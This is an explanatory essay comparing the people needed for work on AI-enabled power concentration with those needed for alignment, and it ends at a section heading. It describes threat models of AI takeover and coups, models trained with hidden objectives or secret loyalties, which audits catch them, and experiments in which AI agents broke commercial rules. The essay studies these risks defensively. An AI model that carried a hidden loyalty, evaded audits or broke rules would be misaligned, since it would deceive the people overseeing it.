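# Who can usefully work on AI-enabled power concentration, and how many, compared with AI alignment

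## The question and its terms

AI-enabled power concentration means a small group of people using AI to gain very large, unchecked and lasting power over everyone else. Alignment is technical work to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Many people who study the dangers of advanced AI care about both, and some of them think power concentration is harder to make progress on. They may be right, but it's hard to judge without asking who would do the work, because what effort achieves depends on the people making it and their training.

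Power-concentration work (research, policy, legal and technical work meant to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration) draws on lawyers, political specialists, national-security officials and people who understand corporate governance. Alignment draws mainly on machine-learning researchers. AI governance is a broader term for law, policy and institutional work on all AI risks, including misaligned AI, so someone can spend a whole career in it without working on power concentration. Published evidence on hiring for power-concentration work is thin, which is a good reason to define the terms before estimating numbers.

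### Two threat models

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how some harm could come about. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, describes the threat model for misaligned AI in three steps: humanity develops superhuman AI; the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it seeks power; and it then seizes power for itself, so that everyone loses, including its developers.

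In Davidson's model of an AI-enabled coup, humanity develops superhuman AI, a small group controls it, and the AI seizes power for that group rather than for itself. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how this could happen. Even a dictator today relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and replacing them with AI systems removes that chance of refusal. The danger grows if the AI workforce answers openly to one leader, if it has a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to work normally), or if only a few people can use the systems that are best at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt such a coup.

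Solving alignment would not remove the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, because a usurper could use an AI system that does exactly what its controllers want. A coup is also possible if alignment fails. Forethought describes a case in which plotters use deceptively misaligned AI, succeed for a while, and then lose everything to the AI.

Work on AI alignment and work on AI-enabled power concentration overlap more in their remedies than in the threats they address. An audit that searches a model for hidden goals is useful whether a goal arose by accident or because a chief executive wanted it there. Security that stops insiders from tampering with training is also useful in both cases. The boundary between the two workforces is therefore blurry, and some machine-learning researchers belong to both.

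Coups are also only one route to power concentration. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes two others. In the first, AI companies come to pay most of a government's taxes, so the government loses a self-interested reason to look after its voters. In the second, which the profile calls epistemic interference, most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interest. The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which route matters most. Their disagreement affects which staff are needed, because auditing AI models, for example, would not reduce a government's dependence on AI companies for tax revenue.

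### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

The comparison of problems usually starts from a framework that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, created and that others then developed. The version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the quantity of interest, the good that one extra person or dollar does, into three factors:

- *Scale*: the good done by solving the problem, or some fixed share of it.
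- *Solvability*: the share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve.
- *Neglectedness*: how much one extra person adds, in percentage terms, to the effort already under way.

Multiplying the three factors cancels the intermediate units and gives the good done per extra person. In practice, 80,000 Hours adds scores on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten. Solvability used to be a qualitative score. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains the switch to measuring it by the effect of doubling the resources spent on a problem. It says a doubling might cut the damage by 10 to 100% where progress is easy, but solve only another 1% where progress is slow.

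An example with invented numbers shows how the factors trade off. Suppose 50 people work on problem P, and doubling their number would solve 1% of it. Suppose 1,000 people work on problem Q, and doubling their number would solve 10% of it. Q looks ten times as solvable, but one more person increases effort by 2% on P and by 0.1% on Q. That person would therefore solve about 0.02% of P or 0.01% of Q. If the two problems are equally bad, one more person would do twice as much good on P.

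Davidson uses this sort of reasoning to support his opinion that, even if a takeover by people were only a tenth as bad as a takeover by AI, the case for working on coups would still be strong because the problem is neglected. A decent objection is that the multiplication treats the two problems as separate. If preventing a human takeover made an AI takeover more likely, the work could do more harm than good, and a human takeover that prevented a much worse one by AI would be an improvement. The strength of this objection depends on the measure. Audits for hidden goals plausibly reduce both risks, but other measures might reduce one while increasing the other.

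The 80,000 Hours framework measures neglectedness by direct effort only, meaning the people consciously working on the problem. Indirect effort lowers the solvability score instead. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few dozen people work directly on AI-enabled power concentration, but courts, legislatures, universities and civil-society groups have long worked on concentrated power in general. Anyone who uses the small headcount without lowering solvability to match will overestimate the value of one more person. The framework also tends to favor a well-chosen narrow problem over a broad one, so comparing "detecting secret loyalties" with "alignment" would bias the result.

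### Average and marginal tractability

People who call a problem hard often mean that solving all of it would take enormous effort. This describes its average tractability, which is total progress divided by total effort. Marginal tractability is how much progress one more person or dollar would add now. A problem can be low on one measure and high on the other.

One reason is diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, and 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of effort solves a similar share of the problem. Going from 50 people to 100 then produces as much progress as going from 200 to 400. If progress is *k* log *N* for a field of *N* people, one more person adds roughly *k*/*N*, so a newcomer to a field of 400 contributes an eighth of what a newcomer to a field of 50 does, even though the problem has not become harder.

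*In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest*, a post by a career coach at 80,000 Hours, describes two people who disagree about some risk. The first thinks each additional person would now be ten times as useful as the second thinks, but that 100 people will be enough to finish the work. The second expects slower progress per person, continuing through perhaps a million people. The second therefore thinks humanity should invest roughly 10,000 times as much in total, but sees less reason for any one person to join today if no one else changes what they work on.

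A reader of the post pointed out that an easy problem will probably get solved without you if hundreds of others are about to start on it, which makes the slow, hard problem the better choice. Judging where one more person would help most therefore requires guessing who else is coming, and in a young field the answer depends mostly on that guess.

Returns also need not be logarithmic. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* compares some problems to Fermat's last theorem, where 99 of the 100 steps of a proof are worth far less than all 100 and nobody knows beforehand how long the work will take. On such a problem, one more person only slightly changes the probability of finishing. Power concentration may be somewhat like this. 80,000 Hours worries that people in authority could remove safeguards when these become inconvenient, in which case a nearly complete set might protect nobody.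 Forethought grants the worry but thinks that a leader acting alone cannot remove some measures, such as government oversight and terms of service with technical enforcement. It also thinks that, overall, countermeasures begun now could bring the risk very low. If Forethought is right, partial progress has some value, but no measurement shows whether it is right.

Returns might increase for a while in a very small field, because early workers make later ones more productive. 80,000 Hours considers this possible but isn't sure, since early workers also produce the most valuable information about whether the problem is worth working on.

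### Absorptive capacity

Marginal tractability concerns the next person, but a funder or training programme with a hundred places to fill also needs to know about the ninety-ninth. The term for this, absorptive capacity, comes from foreign aid. According to Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney (2007), in *Big Push versus Absorptive Capacity*, the World Bank's original lending arm acknowledged limits on what a poor country could absorb as early as 1949. The term has since acquired four meanings in the aid literature: delays in spending promised aid, macroeconomic trouble such as an overvalued currency, weakened institutions, and a fall in the marginal return on aid beyond a certain point. They call falling returns the more classical meaning.

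Adler's *Absorptive Capacity* (1965), a paper for the Brookings Institution, is the most useful source here because Adler objected to economists using the term as if its meaning were obvious. Adler plotted the expected return on investment against the amount invested, and defined absorptive capacity as the amount a country can take before the return drops below what the investor finds acceptable. Capacity therefore rises if the investor will accept a lower return. Economists had talked as though a country had a fixed limit, but that would require that beyond some sum no remaining project yielded a positive return, which Adler thought unlikely.

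How steeply the curve falls depends on what Adler called co-operant factors, the other things capital needs, such as workers with the right skills. He expected the curve in poor countries to start high and drop sharply, because the first investments would earn excellent returns but there would then be too few people to run the next ones. A new field of research may follow a similar pattern, though this is only an analogy.

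*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) gave the term its usual meaning among business scholars, which is a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. This ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know. The paper is about knowledge rather than headcounts, but one of its observations also applies here. A firm can appoint a gatekeeper to translate outside expertise for everybody else, but the gatekeeper achieves little unless those colleagues have some background of their own. An AI company that hires a single constitutional lawyer may have the same problem.

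For a field of work, absorptive capacity is the number of additional people the field can put to useful work in a given period. This is Adler's sense with people in place of capital. The number depends on what counts as useful, so two observers with different standards will report different capacities for the same field. The co-operant factors include experienced supervisors and employers with posts to offer. The period matters because capacity can change. *Aid absorption* (Haider 2018), a review of the evidence for the British government, reports that successful reforms can raise a country's capacity and that a rapid increase in aid can strain a system already in trouble. A field might be able to absorb ten people a year for a decade but not a hundred in one spring.

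Adler's chart shows both concepts. Marginal tractability is the height of the curve at today's staffing, and absorptive capacity is how far one can move right from there before the curve falls below the bar. A field can have very high marginal tractability but little absorptive capacity.

### Three questions that get run together

"Is power concentration more tractable than alignment?" can mean at least three things. Can anyone solve the problem, given enough effort? How many more people could help solve it? Should a particular person be one of them?

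A problem can be important and solvable but still need only a few people with particular skills. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI systems from several suppliers, so that no single company's product controls the armed forces. Suppose, as an illustration, that a legislature is ready to write this into procurement law. The problem is then quite solvable, but the bill needs perhaps four people who know defence procurement and can draft legislation, and a fifth would have nothing useful to do. A former committee lawyer whom the legislators trust should probably leave other work to become one of the four. A brilliant machine-learning researcher should not join, even if they believe the bill is important and likely to pass. Similarly, 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but thinks most people should not work on it directly yet.

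Even if power concentration is a harder problem than alignment, it doesn't follow that a lawyer should retrain in machine learning. Personal fit, meaning how productive a particular person would be in a particular job, can easily outweigh the difference between problems. 80,000 Hours gives it up to four points on its logarithmic scale, which is a factor of a hundred. The organisation only starts to feel reasonably confident that one problem ranks above another when the gap between them is also four points. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the two fields and both be right to choose differently.

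Fit concerns one person in isolation. When many people are choosing at once, comparative advantage matters instead. Someone has a comparative advantage in one kind of work if they are better at it, relative to another kind, than other people are.

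## Tasks for lawyers, political specialists, security officials and corporate-governance experts

The table lists tasks in power-concentration work, to help readers judge where they have a comparative advantage. The products come from *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, by the funder Longview Philanthropy, which closed on 2 July 2026 and gives example projects under each of twelve priority areas. Some are narrowed to something a person could finish. Longview doesn't say which skill each area needs or who would have to adopt the result, so the second and fourth columns are inferences.

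| Priority area | Main skill | A concrete product | Who would have to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational research | Political philosophy, institutional economics | A design for a public-private AI project that keeps control distributed | Funders and researchers, later governments |
| Situation monitoring | Open-source investigation, legal analysis | A tracker of agreements between governments and AI companies | Journalists and legislators who act on it |
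| AI integrity and secret loyalties | Machine learning, computer security | An independent registry of digital fingerprints of AI models | AI companies, possibly regulators |
| Frontier company policies | Corporate governance, contract law | Published limits on what a company will supply to governments | Boards and chief executives |
| Law-following AI | Law and machine learning together | Guidance on orders that look valid but that a court would probably reject | AI companies and legislatures |
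| Oversight of AI in government | Legislative drafting, administrative law | A rule that makes AI chat logs official records | Legislatures and government agencies |
| Misuse of autonomous weapons | Military command and procurement | A chain of command for networks of armed drones | Defence ministries, legislatures, treaty parties |
| AI-enabled mass surveillance | Privacy and constitutional law | A model statute on domestic surveillance with AI | Legislatures |
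| Political economy | Economics, tax policy | A tax system for a state that gets most of its revenue from AI | Finance ministries and legislatures |
| AI tools for citizens | Software and machine learning | A test of whether models represent opposing positions accurately | AI companies and the tools' users |
| Compute in democracies | Industrial policy, international relations | An analysis of where data centres are going and who will control them | Governments of allied democracies |
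| Field-building | Teaching, organising | A training programme with mentors | Funders and universities |

Machine learning is the main skill in two of the twelve rows and the joint main skill, with law, in another. The other nine mostly need people from other fields. The areas could differ enormously in size, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of the jobs are for non-technical people.

The last column matters because a draft bill reduces no risk until a legislature passes it, whereas other researchers can immediately use a better method for testing models. Much of the work in the other nine rows therefore consists of persuading a small number of busy people to act.

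Longview also thinks most of these areas already have active research communities. It wants them to take continued AI progress seriously instead of fixating on what AI could do in mid-2026. An expert on today's surveillance law would have the right background but would probably have to shift to questions about more capable AI.

### Law: what an AI should do with a doubtful order

Law-following AI systems are designed to refuse illegal actions, even when their operators order them. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse illegal orders, and law-following AI is meant to keep that check in place when AI replaces them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for the idea and calls it perhaps one of the most neglected and urgent topics in law.

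O'Keefe and colleagues think lawsuits after an illegal act have a role, but that immunities and indemnities make them a weak deterrent against governments and officials. For government roles in which lawbreaking would threaten life or liberty, they would have the state test each AI agent before deployment and allow only those that reach a minimum score. Congress could also declare void any official act by an untested agent.

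Their article ends with thirteen open legal questions. To see what answering a few of them involves, suppose a lawyer has to write the rules for an AI agent in an interior ministry, and an official orders the agent to compile a list of protest organisers from location data the ministry bought from a broker.

The lawyer starts by choosing which laws bind the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues think that requiring obedience to every law might be too burdensome, and that the Constitution matters far more than the rule against jaywalking. For the ministry's agent, the laws would presumably include the constitution, the criminal code and the surveillance statutes. These still leave gaps, because buying the data might be legal even where collecting it directly would require a warrant, and an agent that followed the letter of the law would then compile the list. Forethought says that some steps towards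 a coup, such as putting a secret loyalty into a model, may not be illegal either and would need a separate prohibition.

Next the lawyer has to decide whose interpretation of the law counts. If an AI agent relies on its own reading, it might reach bizarre conclusions and act on them. Predicting what a court would decide gives the agent a human authority to follow, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. The prediction also has to leave out everything the agent could do to influence the case, such as bribing the judge, hiding evidence or persuading a president to issue a pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues find a partial model in American federal courts, which sometimes have to predict how a state's highest court would rule and can't base that prediction on how easily its swing vote could be bribed.

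Deferring to human interpreters can itself concentrate power. If every agent obeyed the latest ruling, one district judge could change the behaviour of all of them at once, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes over interpretation to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. Forethought considers training AI to predict and follow the judgments of a special committee, but notes that the committee could use this obedience to stage a coup. In the United States, the president also has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, so a statute that required agents to refuse the president's interpretation might be unconstitutional.

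The lawyer's third decision is how sure the agent must be that an order is illegal before it refuses. To illustrate with made-up percentages, suppose the agent sees a 40% chance that the order is illegal. It would compile the list if the threshold were 50% and refuse if it were 20%, but the lower threshold would also make it refuse many lawful orders. One sensible approach is to set the threshold low for acts that are hard to undo and higher for routine paperwork. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that an agent should never risk breaking a law, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to evolve.

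More than forty scholars discussed these problems at Cambridge in August 2025 but reached no widespread consensus, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Some pointed out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Others objected to giving AI agents legal duties without legal rights. They thought a fair hearing on whether an agent had broken the law might require giving it a right to counsel or appeal. Some also worried that treating the agent as responsible would distract attention from its developer. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines the same proposal through comparative law and asks whether it is technically feasible.

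Perhaps the most serious objection to law-following AI is that it is only as good as the law. In an autocracy, it could enforce repression very efficiently. O'Keefe and colleagues list this problem among their open questions. It also arises in a democracy if the leader changes the law to permit an order before giving it.

Somebody has to test whether models obey whatever rules the lawyers choose. *ScrapeBench* (2026) measures whether AI agents respect websites' prohibitions on automated data collection. Under neutral instructions, they complied less than 5% of the time. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) ran twelve language models as company purchasing assistants and found that putting a rule in a model's standing instructions was not enough to ensure compliance. Specifying the penalty could backfire, because it turned the obligation into a calculation that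 favoured breaking the rule. Both experiments concern commercial rules, so they are only indirect evidence about how an agent would treat an illegal order from a minister.

The questions in this agenda are unusually well defined for power-concentration work, though their answers remain unclear. Some take years of experience to address. A recent graduate, for example, is unlikely to settle how far Congress can limit the president's interpretation of the law. Building tests and collecting hard cases is more accessible, and a newcomer with a supervisor could start now, although Kolt and Caputo (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, stress that the field needs law and computer science together. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) began as a project in SPAR, a research fellowship on AI risks. It also had support from a university laboratory, so it is weak evidence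 of what someone could do alone.

### Politics: getting logs and whistleblower protection into law

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* contains four proposals for oversight in the United States. Agencies would keep comprehensive logs of their AI use as federal records. Software would flag suspicious AI behaviour to a court or congressional committee. National security whistleblowers would have more freedom to talk to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI used in national security.

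A political specialist first has to turn the one-sentence proposal for logs of officials' AI use into a provision that an agency can follow. This means deciding whether a log includes only the official's instruction or also the steps the AI took, how long the agency keeps it, and who can read it and for what purpose. Longview Philanthropy wants courts to control access and the law to limit how anyone uses the records. This seems wise, since a leader could search an archive of everything that civil servants ask an AI to find the disloyal ones.

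The provision then needs a bill. Congress is passing fewer bills, but every year it has to pass one authorising defence and another authorising intelligence, and Forethought thinks it is easier to add new text to these. Someone has to find a sponsor on the right committee, get the text in before the committee votes, defend it on the floor, and keep it in the bill while the House and Senate negotiate a common version.

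The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 shows both the promise and the difficulty of this route. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the committee considered about 70 amendments from members in a 14-hour session on 4 June 2026. Its bill included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. The full House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Senate had already stalled because a vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier.

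A programme for AI incidents would presumably catch systems that malfunction but not a system that carries out an illegal order without error, so it can't replace a record of orders. The House committee's bill also included a framework for deploying AI models faster. A specialist in power concentration would therefore have to read each provision for its effect on who can check whom, rather than count the provisions that mention AI.

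Whistleblower protection would go through the same stages but would be harder to draft. Drafters have to specify whether it covers an engineer at an AI company that supplies the army, as well as the soldiers and civil servants who use the product. They also have to name people who can lawfully hear classified information, and set penalties heavy enough to deter retaliation. Longview would also fund systems that let government AI report illegal requests. Drafters would then have to decide who investigates these reports and what happens after a false alarm.

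Forethought thinks Congress is currently receptive. A conflict between the AI company Anthropic and the Defense Department drew Congress's attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance, and a change of party control could make it more willing to conduct oversight. Scandals can also make new laws possible. In the 1970s, the Church Committee's investigation of the intelligence agencies led to a law on foreign-intelligence surveillance. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon. That disagreement might motivate oversight, but it might also make the subject partisan, and Longview refuses to fund partisan proposals.

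80,000 Hours notes that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so. Anyone drafting oversight rules needs the political judgement to see which institution gains from them, or the rules could make things worse.

The goals of this work are fairly clear, but the text is mostly unwritten. Drafting and negotiating it takes experience on a committee's staff or in a legislative drafting office, and contacts in both parties help greatly. A newcomer could start on supporting work. Forethought suggests requesting public records on government AI purchases and building a tracker of relevant orders and directives. It considers these projects very tractable because anyone can begin, but worries that the results might not make much difference. Supervision is available in a few places. For example, MATS's *Dave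 Banerjee* describes a Washington mentor in a research-training programme who works on automated oversight of government AI.

### National security: who can command the machines

During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, several military commanders refused orders, and Forethought thinks they probably prevented a catastrophe. Rules for military AI would have to replace the protection that such people provide. In the United States, Forethought says, the only rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive that the government could rescind at any time, and no rules deal specifically with general-purpose AI in the military.

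A security official writing better rules would first have to decide how much force is too much for one person to direct. The limit should probably be low, because small forces have overthrown governments. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 troops deposed the president in 1967. A rule that limited each person to 1% of an army's autonomous systems could be too loose. In a hypothetical army with 500,000 of them, it would let one person control 5,000. Small forces succeed when other forces don't intervene, so the official also has to ask who could respond if one unit went rogue.

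Forethought proposes two ways of spreading control. Lower-ranking officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that a general would have to go through human subordinates to direct a large force. Alternatively, a large force could act as one, but several people would have to approve orders to it. Forethought suggests requiring more approvals for larger changes in objectives, and possibly a court with the power to veto unlawful orders.

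Requiring several people to approve an order gives almost no protection without a rule on who appoints them. If five officers must all agree, and each independently has a 30% chance of going along with an unlawful order, the order gets through with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If one leader chose all five for their loyalty, the probability might be close to 100%. Approvals also take time, and an enemy might kill an approver or cut communications, so the rules need a fallback that a plotter can't trigger on purpose.

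The official then has to work through cases where the system should refuse. Forethought tentatively suggests banning AI weapons from firing on their own country's citizens, but recognises that such rules could have dangerous edge cases. The Cambridge workshop on law-following AI discussed a related difficulty with the laws of war. Whether an attack is lawful can depend on the military advantage it offers, which is very hard to reduce to a formula. A weapon that refused too often would put its own side's soldiers in danger.

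Procurement officers could write some of these protections into contracts. They would first ask which AI systems a supplier uses. Buying from several manufacturers achieves little if they all rely on the same AI project to design or pilot their weapons, because one secret loyalty could still affect every weapon. A contract could also require an off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation, and require that several independent teams be able to test the system before the army accepts it.

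This work may soon become more urgent. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the committee's bill would authorise a separate combatant command for autonomous systems. This could put a lot of force under one chain of command, although the effect depends on the command's internal rules. An article in War on the Rocks points out that nearly everyone wants "trustworthy" military AI, but nobody has settled who should define the word.

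The aim is clear, but the crucial numbers of weapons, approvers and suppliers are missing. Choosing them takes experience of military command or weapons procurement, and probably access to classified information. This is a poor place for most newcomers to start, except on historical studies of coups and unclassified comparisons of command structures. Even specialists in autonomous weapons would have to adjust, because Longview Philanthropy is mainly interested in the power that much more autonomous future systems could give a few people, and less in current debates about human control and the laws of war.

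### Corporate governance: keeping one executive from controlling a model alone

A chief executive who can get a model trained, change its instructions and erase the evidence doesn't need to break into anything. Forethought considers senior insiders the most significant threat to the security of AI projects for this reason. A corporate-governance expert hired to fix the problem might proceed as follows:

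1. List the powers that add up to control of a model. They include copying it, altering its training data, editing its model spec (the document that describes how it should behave), running a version without safeguards and switching off the logs. Find out who holds each power now.
2. Split them up. Forethought recommends that separate teams control different stages of development, that several people review all the code, and that access to a model without safeguards require permission from more than one person. Projects that use a lot of computing power could need more signatures.
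3. Record how staff use the most capable models internally, and send the records to someone the chief executive can't dismiss.
4. Give an independent board the right to see those records, question employees privately and stop a project.
5. Put matching limits into contracts with governments, so that neither side can approve an especially dangerous use alone.
6. Have a team try to beat the system, with the same access that a senior executive would have.

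*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers the third step. It recommends a risk report whenever a company deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The company would report signs of insider threats to regulators confidentially. This helps if the regulator is independent, but less so if the plotter is in the government.

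Boards already have some legal reason to pay attention. Under the Caremark doctrine, from a Delaware court case, directors can breach their duties by failing to set up any proper system of oversight. The American law firm Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* argues that scattered checks at the operating level aren't enough and that boards need a view of AI risk across the whole company. However, directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so it might not stop a chief executive from having sole access to the best model if that were good for profits. A corporate-governance expert would probably have to write limits on such access into the company's own rules, and then check whether the chief executive has enough votes to replace the board and repeal them.

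In its 2025 report on coups, Forethought called contracts between companies and governments a particularly promising way to distribute influence, because they are relatively easy to write and address a significant part of the risk. In a later article on government deployment, Forethought was less optimistic that companies could police how governments use their systems, since contracts often require companies to retain no data. A veto is of limited use to a company that can't see what the government is doing. One answer is to keep the logs inside government and give an outside auditor or a legislative committee access to them, which again makes this a problem for political specialists.

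Access controls and code review are the best-defined part of this work, and board powers are less well defined. The whole task needs someone who has dealt with boards, such as a company lawyer, company secretary or senior internal auditor, and an engineer who can explain how the company trains its models. A newcomer could begin by comparing companies' published policies or drafting sample rules for a board. Only insiders can complete the first step on the list, though, and the people whose power the rules would limit may have to approve them. Forethought adds that inconvenient rules are easier to remove, so an expert may achieve more by making the controls convenient than by making them strict.

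### How well scoped is the policy work?

80,000 Hours thinks some people could already do good work on four agendas: law-following AI, audits and security against tampering, AI tools for reasoning and coordination, and policies that distribute power over AI. It describes the policies as "less well-scoped" than the rest. But a technically trained researcher who mapped the field in 2026 suspects policy will have the largest effect, and regards economic power as the hardest part of the problem for technical people to solve.

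Both could be right, because the researcher is guessing how much a success would change, while 80,000 Hours is judging how clearly anyone can describe the work. Neither opinion is based on a measurement. Law-following AI is one of the better-scoped agendas on the 80,000 Hours list, and much of it is legal work, so the 80,000 Hours remark is not a contrast between technical work and everything else.

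The remark probably predates the lists from Longview and Forethought, which divide the policy work into smaller pieces. Some are now quite specific, such as making AI logs into federal records. Others are still little more than headings. For example, Longview invites research on "regulatory options on procurement frameworks", but a researcher would first have to work out what the problem is.

Forethought thinks many of its ideas are more tractable than they look, because AI companies are writing model specs now and Congress has to pass certain bills every year. It also expects that a government creating its own AI project in a crisis would use whatever plan already existed. This is a good argument for drafting early but a weaker one for sending many people, since a vague area mainly needs someone who has written a procurement rule or a statute before and can define specific tasks. Until those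 tasks are defined, a beginner is likely to be more useful building a test of legal compliance or tracking government purchases than devising a policy from scratch.

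## Machine-learning work in alignment and in power-concentration research

Machine learning is the main skill needed in only two of Longview Philanthropy's twelve priority areas, but most people who could do that work would also make good alignment researchers. Whether the two fields draw on different people therefore depends on how similar their technical jobs are and how long those jobs will last, since AI systems can now do some alignment research.

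### What alignment researchers do

An alignment researcher often starts with something a language model does wrong, such as sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user who is mistaken. The researcher might guess that a model would give in less often after training on conversations in which an assistant politely disagrees. They would then collect a few thousand such conversations, train the model on them, and measure how often it still gives in. If the rate drops, they check whether the model has only learned the style of the test questions, now contradicts users who are right, or has become worse at maths. They often find a problem and try something else.

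*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a loop much like this one as slow and attributes this to limits on researchers' time. Nearly every step involves writing code, running training jobs or working out why a result looks odd. Someone without machine-learning skills would have to ask a colleague to do most of it, which is the main reason most alignment positions require those skills.

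The leading AI companies have a second kind of safety job. In interviews with MATS, the research-training programme, hiring managers distinguished researchers, who test new ideas, from implementation engineers, who build the ideas into products. An implementation engineer has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or at getting facts right. This takes senior software skills, usually acquired over years in industry, and companies mostly fill these jobs from existing staff. Newcomers from fellowships have a better chance of getting research jobs.

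### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

Kidd (2024), in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, reported on 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The study sorted the people whom technical teams want into three types:

- *Iterators* run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda.
- *Connectors* create new research agendas, often by linking a theory to experiments that could test it.
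- *Amplifiers* manage people and projects, and translate technical work for those who have to act on it.

An iterator studying sycophancy might compare twenty sets of training conversations. A connector might ask whether flattery and lying have a common cause inside the model, and work out how to test this. An amplifier would keep the comparison on schedule and explain the result to a regulator.

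According to MATS, safety teams at the biggest AI companies most wanted iterators in 2024, as did technical organisations with fewer than ten staff. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers, presumably because they had grown too large for a founder to manage everybody. Few organisations were looking for connectors because, MATS explains, most organisations begin with one connector who has an agenda, and everyone else iterates.

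Connectors are also hard to produce. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* attributes this to the long immersion in study and debate they need, whereas people can become iterators or amplifiers through technical experience and on-the-job training. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that amplifiers offered the easiest gains for anyone trying to build the field.

The three types fit policy work less well. MATS thinks many governance posts are broadly amplifier posts, but that they also require someone who knows an institution from the inside and can get it to act on an idea. Other policy tasks need a connector because someone has to start the agenda. One example is working out how many armed drones one officer should command.

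### Auditing models for secret loyalties

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as a disposition that someone intentionally caused, that favours a specific actor (the principal), and that users, operators and auditors don't know about. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to be looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, but it shows what one might look like from outside.

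A model with a very narrow secret loyalty does one fixed thing in response to a particular signal, while a model with a very broad one treats every task as a possible chance to help its principal and uses its own judgement about how. Researchers have built narrow loyalties for testing. Broad ones matter more for coups, but whether anyone can build them with current methods is an open question.

Much of the work on finding them builds on an alignment experiment by Marks and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises the design, one team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to keep that objective secret. Other teams then had to discover the objective without hints. They could test the model's behaviour, examine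 its internal calculations with interpretability tools, and search its training data. Several teams succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

An outside auditor who receives only the finished model is in roughly the same position as the team that failed. To do better, the auditor would need the company's training data, which the company probably regards as a trade secret. Lawyers would be needed to negotiate that access or write it into law.

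Showing which auditing methods work in general takes more than one experiment on one model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it resists disclosing. The behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which uses a second model to write varied prompts.

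These measurements probably overstate the investigator's ability. Sheshadri and colleagues let it submit ten guesses and counted an attempt as a success if any of them was right. Results also varied a lot with how the team had made each model, so 58% isn't a reliable estimate of the chance of catching a real secret loyalty. Some tools lowered the success rate, and one that was meant to make the model more honest cut it to 22.3%. Others produced good evidence when the team tested them alone, but the investigator didn't use it or couldn't separate it from noise. Fixing problems like these is typical work for iterators.

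Lamerton and Roger tested narrow loyalties in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They found that auditors who could only question a model rarely detected the loyalty, although knowing the principal helped. Monitoring the training data was a much better defence. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* is more cautious about data monitoring, because harmful training data can look innocuous. Still, the results so far favour auditors who can see how a model was made over those who can only talk to it.

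Tom Davidson of Forethought wants researchers to find out what access a defender needs to win reliably, so that companies can organise training accordingly. On episode 46 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he guessed that the first step would be an agenda that mapped the subject and adapted existing alignment techniques to it. This was a job for a connector, and several people have since done parts of it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) sets out one group of projects, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sets out five directions, including testing existing defences, protecting monitoring systems from tampering, and removing a loyalty without knowing what triggers it. Much of the next work should therefore suit iterators.

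### Testing specifications and training models to follow the law

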